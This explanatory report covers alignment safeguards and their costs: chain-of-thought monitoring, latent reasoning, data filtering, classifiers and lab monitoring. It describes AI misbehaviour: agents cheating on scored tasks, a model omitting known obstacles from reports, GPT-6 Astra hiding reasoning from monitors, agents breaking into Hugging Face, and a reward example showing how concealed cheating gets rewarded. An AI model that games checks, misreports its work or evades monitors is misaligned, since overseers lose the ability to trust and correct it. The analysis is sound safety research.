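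GPT-6.2 Astra scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. OpenAI evidently did not require the new model to match the old one on every measure of honesty before release.

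### Automated alignment researchers

If misbehaviour limits what people can use a model for, faster alignment research could raise usable capability sooner. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some of this research. They assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten known failures, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking.

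The agents began with a survey of published methods. Each agent then proposed a way to train a small open model, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and had about 30 minutes on one processor to carry it out. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions. For each safety test, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

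share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

It then combined the results of the three to five safety tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but none on the third would score zero, instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one test. The program also rejected any method that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

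For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method improved the model on a safety test the agents had not seen. The improvement also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimized for only one test, the improvement did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. On all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

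The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well by luck. The result is better evidence that agents can try many possible fixes with little effort than that they are better alignment researchers.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, so its 65% score was not due to those 2,400 examples alone. The researchers did not test whether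 such improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may cause much of the misbehaviour.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated as well. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but the team warns that an agent more intent on reward might hide its cheating better.

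Automated research may also help less with the failures that limit long-running models. In a 48-hour search, each agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one run if a fault takes two days to appear. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If they are right, a safety gate would limit the growth of usable capability to the pace of alignment.

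Some alignment questions have no reliable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next model is safe, even if none of the AI agents intends to deceive anyone. People and agents might miss the same errors, and developers would then go ahead with false confidence.

Agents also still need help with ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged these tasks, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. A person may step in because the model lacks a skill or because the goal has changed, so an intervention doesn't always indicate misalignment. Either way, a job that may need help at any moment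 cannot reliably run overnight. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, so the time people have for supervision could limit further use of agents.

### Faults that customers do not notice

Misbehaviour costs developers money, which gives them a reason to invest in alignment, but customers pay for how reliable a model seems. They will complain about an agent that deletes their files or leaves work unfinished, but they may never notice one that omits an awkward detail from its report, and they may like one that flatters them.

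OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Users in small trials before the release had liked the new version, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The flattery was so obvious that public complaints prompted OpenAI to act, but a subtler version might have kept its good ratings and stayed in the product.

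Training against visible faults can also leave hidden ones untouched. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times, and its developer can detect 80 of those cases. If further training removes 95% of the detectable misbehaviour and none of the rest, the developer will see four cases instead of 80, but another 20 will remain undetected. The true rate will have fallen by 76%. If training also teaches the model to hide what it used to do openly, the true rate may hardly fall.

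METR raises a similar concern about the successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be more worried if they showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour and would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too.

Commercial pressure helps with some faults that customers cannot see at first. A company that uses agents in its own research suffers when they falsify results, and OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model through internal use. But companies can only fix faults that somebody discovers. According to METR, outsiders who test a model before release cannot rule out that it is merely evading its monitors, because ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

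## Requirements on training data and on readable reasoning

Some alignment requirements change how developers build a model. A requirement that people be able to read a model's reasoning makes designs that reason without words less attractive. When developers have to control pre-training data, they change the knowledge and tendencies the model brings to all later training. Either requirement can redirect the growth of capabilities, even if it hardly slows that growth.

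### The chain of thought

Researchers call the working that a reasoning model writes out its chain of thought. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information upwards through a stack of layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in current frontier models at around 100. The top layer produces the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Information cannot travel from a late layer back to an early one, so a model that needs to build on a late result must write it down and read it back in. This limits how many steps of processing can follow one another:

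longest chain of steps without writing = L

longest chain of steps with n written tokens ≈ L × n

Here L is the number of layers. A model with 100 layers can take at most 100 steps in a row without writing anything. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can take about 100,000 steps.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models have to use the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough. People can usually understand this reasoning because models learned to write from human text. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to. This habit also helps people spot misbehaviour, but it is less dependable because further training could remove it.

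A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit a flaw in a test often state the plan openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The chain of thought can also show that a test is broken or that the model knows it is being tested. Investigators relied on chains of thought after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led the inquiry by the nonprofit Redwood Research, as saying that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

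### Why developers avoid training on the reasoning

In most reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward depends only on the result, so training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought. A developer might be tempted to create that incentive by deducting reward whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat there.

Suppose an answer that passes the tests earns 1 point, honest attempts pass 10% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor deducts 1 point whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat.

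| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 |
| Works honestly | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating earn less reward than honest work, but hidden cheating still earns the highest reward. If the model can cheat without writing down the plan, training will favour that, and the cheating will continue without the evidence that let the developer see it. Korbak and colleagues, citing 2025 work led by Bowen Baker at OpenAI, similarly warn that training directly on the chain of thought may make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

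OpenAI has tried not to supervise its models' reasoning since o1-preview, its first reasoning model, according to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable, and also to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Developers who follow this rule cannot penalize long-winded reasoning to save compute. They also cannot reward a model for each valid step of an argument, even though doing so might help on problems where only the final answer is easy to check. The rule can also hinder alignment, because supervising the reasoning might teach a model to reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues therefore do not want an absolute ban. They say a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

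The rule is also hard to keep. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good can change its reasoning too. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of software tools. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which leaves less of the process unsupervised.

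### The monitorability tax

Developers need a way to measure monitorability before they can require it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model grade chains of thought on whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models received high grades on difficult tests. The researchers warn that these grades describe ordinary behaviour and cannot replace tests on models that are deliberately trying to evade a monitor.

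OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) instead measured how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour. The company built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some made one change to the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. Others used mathematics problems with only a few valid solutions and checked whether the monitor could identify the one the model had used. A third group checked whether the monitor could detect outcomes such as reward hacking.

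OpenAI plotted the results with a score called G-mean², which multiplies two rates:

G-mean² = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.86, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

Most of the frontier reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, including one of whether reasoning about flattery was visible. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that it could not rule out a decline at much larger scale from only two runs.

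OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It then compared models of different sizes that had reached the same level of ability. A larger model does more processing for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The company found that a smaller model given more time to reason could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

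The monitorability tax is OpenAI's term for the extra compute and small loss of capability that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable. The compute a model needs to write an answer is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it writes. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while one with 25 billion needs 12,000. A developer who chooses the smaller model to keep reasoning readable then uses 50% more compute, which is the tax.

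By the earlier formula, a 50% overhead on all of a developer's compute would cause a delay of about three months when compute grows fivefold a year. The real delay would be much shorter, because the overhead applies only when a model is in use and smaller models need less compute to pre-train. But users might also wait longer for answers, which OpenAI did not count. The exact trade-off is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the results for its medium-sized model noticeably departed from the pattern of the others.

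A requirement to keep monitorability above some level would therefore favour smaller models that write more over larger ones that write less. OpenAI found that monitoring was more effective when it asked a model follow-up questions about its answer and read the new reasoning, so a developer might need to use extra compute only on doubtful cases.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

A readability requirement most disfavours designs that reason in vectors, the lists of thousands of numbers that a model uses to represent its intermediate results. Ordinarily, a model has to turn such a result into a token before it can send it back to the first layer. In a design with latent reasoning, sometimes called "neuralese", the model sends back the vector itself, which people cannot yet read reliably.

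Vectors are attractive because they can hold far more information than words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 80,000 bits. A model would use only part of that capacity, but it could use a vector to keep several half-formed ideas, most of which it would lose if it had to choose one word.

A milder version, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer, sends information through some of the layers more than once before the model writes the next token:

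depth = layers used once + (looped layers × number of passes)

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. Its depth is 2 + (2 × 3) = 8, although it has the parameters of a four-layer model. Looping uses more compute per token, but the model may need fewer tokens or fewer parameters for the same result. Looping is less powerful than adding new layers, which can store more knowledge.

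In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique in GPT-6 Astra to improve its performance. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the method can considerably reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Neither article quantifies the saving. If it were a fifth, a developer that refused to use the method would need 25% more compute than one that used it. This would delay the developer by at most about seven weeks if compute grows fivefold a year.

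Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. According to Astral Codex Ten, Pachocki also said that the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but suppose it was 120 and Astra's depth is 240. If each layer performs one step, a plan that takes 1,000 steps in a row would have to pass through written text at least eight times in GPT-4 and at least four times in Astra. That is a real loss of visibility, but a conventional model with 240 layers would cause the same loss, and few people objected when developers added layers in the past.

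Critics worried more about where the technique could lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts told Kahn that other companies would probably copy the method and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. On this view, the total depth a developer allows matters more than whether the model uses loops. A limit on depth would also cover conventional models with very many layers, which a ban on loops would miss.

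### The call to preserve readable reasoning

The supposed red line came largely from *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025. About 40 researchers signed it, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed, and Greenblatt later said that the reported change to Astra "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

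The paper asks developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. If a new design has no readable chain of thought, the developer might reject it, or use it and explain the decision publicly. The paper does not forbid latent reasoning, and its signatories spoke for themselves, not their employers, so OpenAI broke no formal commitment by using recurrent depth. Critics could still fairly ask the company to explain the choice.

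One objection to this approach is that the chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model can reach a decision for one reason and write down another, or leave out an important step. Earlier experiments had found such omissions. Korbak and colleagues accept this but argue that a monitor can catch much misbehaviour without a complete record. Their argument is strongest for plans too long for the model to carry out without writing. It is weaker for harmful actions that take little thought, such as deleting a file, and it will cover fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing.

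A clean chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, while an openly stated plan to cheat is strong evidence that something is wrong. Requirements that treat the two as equally informative could give developers false confidence. They could also keep developers monitoring the chain of thought even if a better method, such as reading a model's internal activity directly, becomes available.

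### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 the concern had become practical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower across most output lengths.

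OpenAI released the model anyway, because its other tests indicated better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is harder to interpret if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought. Suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 of those cases and 40 of Astra's. Astra misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still catches 80% of cases, but 80 times if it now catches only half. Tests that check a model's actions directly, such as whether it attacked an unauthorized target, avoid this problem.

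The cause of the decline is in dispute. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now a researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to the models' greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. In a talk the year before, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), he had listed a shift towards latent reasoning among four threats to monitoring. Pachocki also points to general progress, saying that models now reason better about their own reasoning and that better pre-training lets them do more without writing anything. To separate these causes from the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with an otherwise similar model without loops.

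If Korbak and Pachocki are right, ordinary improvements would erode monitorability even if developers avoided latent reasoning. A strict requirement would then slow growth as well as redirect it. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but according to Gizmodo the card does not define the limit. Until OpenAI defines it, outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to stopping a release.

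In November 2026, Anthropic announced its practice of assessing major algorithmic advances before it trains with them. Rejecting a method at that stage is much cheaper than rejecting a finished model, which the developer has already paid for and may be reluctant to replace with a different design. Mathur gives no pass mark and names no method that Anthropic has rejected, so it is unclear whether the practice has changed what the company builds.

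### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can also shape a model by filtering out pre-training text that would teach it something dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject, and adding it through later training was far harder than with models protected only by post-training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool.

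Filtering weapons information out of training data is meant to make a model worse at answering questions about weapons. By contrast, when RLHF made InstructGPT worse at translation, OpenAI wanted to keep that skill and tried to recover it. Suppose a filtered model scores 30 points lower on a test of weapons knowledge and 2 points lower on a test of ordinary biology. Only the 2 points count toward the alignment tax, or more exactly the safety tax, since this kind of filtering mainly prevents misuse. Averaging the two tests would show a loss of 16 points and greatly overstate how much useful ability the model lost.

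The boundary is sometimes less clear. The same knowledge about viruses can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and a broad filter removes it for both uses. Researchers with a legitimate need would then have to supply the missing information themselves or use a different model.

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, and someone with access to them may be able to recover it. Filtering the pre-training data is therefore especially useful for models whose weights the developer publishes. However, filtering mistakes are harder to correct. A developer can adjust a refusal rule in post-training, but if a filter has removed too much, the developer must teach the model the missing material later or repeat pre-training.

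### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also filter training data to shape a model's behaviour. The web contains many stories and technical discussions in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only what the text said about AI.

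For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, which meant discarding about 9% of the pre-training documents. For another, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. In one situation, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or to preserve the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered only some of the situations, so the researchers could check whether their effect extended to the rest.

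| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 49 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 48 |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 45 |

The misalignment figures are for base models. The last column is the average of seven ability tests after post-training. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has read almost nothing about AI has not learned to recognize a harmful choice, whereas many of the added documents describe an AI system considering such a choice and rejecting it.

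A fourth model, trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI, made misaligned choices 51% of the time in the covered situations and 40% in the others, the same as the ordinary model. After the same post-training, it behaved better than the ordinary model, possibly because clear examples of bad behaviour are easier to train away. The harm from training on documents about dangerous AI therefore seems smaller and less certain than the benefit of good examples.

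The benefit persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Developers also don't need to include the documents from the start of pre-training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% when the documents were present throughout. That stage added about 0.2% to the training text. If the compute rose in proportion, the delay would be less than half a day at fivefold growth, plus the time needed to write and check the documents.

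Tice and colleagues describe the loss of ability as minimal, at 2 to 4 points on average, but the losses on some tests were larger. Adding documents throughout training lowered the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 66 to 55. Each PIQA question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 and the model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Adding the documents only at the end reduced that loss to 3 points but lowered the score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, from 53 to 47. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, so chance may explain part of these differences. They expect better mixtures of text to reduce the loss.

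The benefit is less certain to survive in a frontier system. The models only had to choose between two written options, and they were too weak to carry out long tasks with software tools. Their post-training also left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers now use on hard problems. Pachocki thinks the main weakness of alignment through pre-training data is that a model that starts with good habits can still learn to bend its reasoning towards a goal if training rewards it enough for reaching it. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

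Even so, leading developers have begun to treat pre-training data as part of alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic is improving its data for this purpose, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. The same work could also help keep reasoning readable. Tice and colleagues note that detailed descriptions of monitoring methods may help a model infer when someone is observing its reasoning. They add that developers may want to filter out such text even if they keep most other discussion of AI.

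## Safeguards that run while a model is in use

A safeguard that checks a finished model's work uses extra compute every time the model runs, whereas changing the training data takes effort only once per model. The checks can also delay responses and sometimes block harmless requests, and the developer may withhold some functions from most users. Many of these safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, so their drawbacks count toward the wider safety tax. Monitors that stop a model from exceeding its authority serve alignment, but they work in much the same way.

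### Checking requests and answers

A classifier here is an AI model that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make weapons. The team started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain English. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of permitted and forbidden content, and the team trained the classifiers on them.

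The input classifier checks the user's prompt and either allows or blocks it. As Claude writes its answer, the output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Checking an answer token by token keeps the wait short. If a model wrote 50 words a second and the classifier had to check a whole 1,000-word answer first, the user would wait 20 seconds before any text appeared.

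A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's prototype, deliberately set to be very strict, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version with the same rules refused about 1.7%. Anthropic then tested a version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, compared with 14% for Claude's training alone, and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the figure is imprecise. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

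This version also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. With a fixed number of processors, a developer could serve about 81% as many requests (1/1.237).

### How the overhead fell to about 1%

Anthropic's next system, from January 2026, uses far less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the request that led to it. At this stage, the safeguard was better at spotting harmful exchanges but used 50% more compute.

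They then cut the cost by checking in two stages. A cheap check screens everything, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more accurate classifier. The average cost of checking an exchange is:

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

Here c₁ is the compute used by the lighter check, c₂ is the compute used by the accurate one, and f is the fraction of exchanges that need both. In the team's first two-stage version, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and f was about 10%. The average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.43 times c₂, and the lighter check used 77% of it.

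The final version made the cheap check almost free by using a linear probe, a simple formula that reuses numbers the main model has already computed:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

The vector a describes the model's internal activity at one token, w and b are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With c₁ close to zero and f at 5.5%, the compute needed falls to about 0.055 times c₂, an eighth of what the earlier two-stage system used.

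When the probe flags an exchange, the second classifier examines it, and the system refuses only if a weighted average of the two scores is too high. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without most users noticing.

| System | Compute used by the safeguard (previous system = 100) | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
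| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| First two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final compute overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for a Sonnet model, which takes less compute to run, so the same classifier adds a larger percentage. But the table compares the compute used by the safeguards alone, which fell by more than 96%.

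The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older figure is an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the newer one is a share of all queries. In the comparison of deployed systems, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refused slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% also includes queries the system correctly refused, so the rate of false alarms is somewhat lower.

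### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because misuse is rare. If m is the share of requests that are misuse, T the share of misuse the classifier catches, and F the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, then:

legitimate share of blocked requests = F(1 − m) / (F(1 − m) + Tm)

Consider a service with 10 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of misuse and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else.

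| | Requests per day | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 95 |
| Legitimate | 9,999,900 | 5,000 |

About 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The false-positive rate would have to be about 50 times lower for misuse to make up even half of them. The developer may still accept this if one of the 95 blocked misuse requests could have led to a catastrophe.

The average also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 100,000 of the daily requests concern chemistry and these account for 4,000 of the false alarms, the classifier wrongly blocks about 4% of chemistry requests and only 0.01% of the rest.

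### OpenAI's monitoring of its own research

OpenAI runs similar checks on models in training. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, it mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, when the company decided that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it has also required monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools.

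This system also works in stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators search the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

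OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference (running a model to produce output), since the model has to attempt each problem before the attempt can be scored. The 20% does not apply to pre-training or to work outside the monitoring rules, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored 30%, the overhead would be 6% of total compute, a delay of about two weeks when compute grows fivefold a year.

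A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers, so the company has to absorb it, which may leave less compute for research. The estimate is much higher than the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers, but the two systems do different work. Anthropic's classifiers check a conversation for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's investigators may have to follow hours of actions to determine whether a model exceeded its authority.

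OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever customers use it with tools, at "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's system card. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the model continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

Long tasks are the most likely to set off false alarms, just as they are the most likely to include violations. A monitor that wrongly stops one action in 10,000 will interrupt nearly 10% of tasks with 1,000 actions. OpenAI hopes future models will be aligned well enough never to trigger these safeguards. That would end the interruptions and save the compute the investigators use, but the first check would still have to run on every token.

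### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards removed. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers (distillation). At launch, when the classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user was notified. Most users would prefer this "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, to a refusal, but they still don't get the model they chose.

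Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests the classifiers were right to flag, but it is still high compared with the 0.05% of queries blocked in January. If each query had a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 20 queries would have a 1% chance of at least one block, so Fable's rate could have been up to five times that. Engineering had made a given level of protection less burdensome, but a more capable model needed broader protection.

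The biology classifier was initially so broad that it caught almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

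Progress in cybersecurity was less steady. In July a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September, interventions per session had fallen by roughly 60% for some users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

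A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops, even if Fable has not begun to answer, and that it charges separately for the fallback answer. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

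### Astra's restricted cyber functions

The standard version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing code to prove that a security flaw is exploitable. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for this work. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access program, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a program for approved defenders.

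Removing filters may not be enough to restore a function, and GPT-5.6, an earlier model, is an example. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different versions of it carried out requests for advanced cybersecurity work.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without the outside filters | 2.0% |
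| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through the stricter Daybreak Red program | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made little difference because Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to make the function available. The test covered only the most sensitive kinds of work, and Daybreak Blue is still meant to help with tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Anthropic, by contrast, can offer the same model to different groups by changing which classifiers run.

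### The gap between existing and available capability

Tiered access leaves the public with less capability than the best models have, and the size of the gap depends on the user's work. If C is the capability of the full model, C_f that of the fallback model, and f the share of a user's work that triggers a fallback, then:

average available capability = (1 − f)C + f × C_f

Suppose the fallback model scores 10 points lower on Epoch's index. A user who gets the fallback for 5% of their work loses half a point on average, or about 12 days of progress at 15 points a year. A virologist who gets it for 80% of their work loses 8 points, or more than six months.

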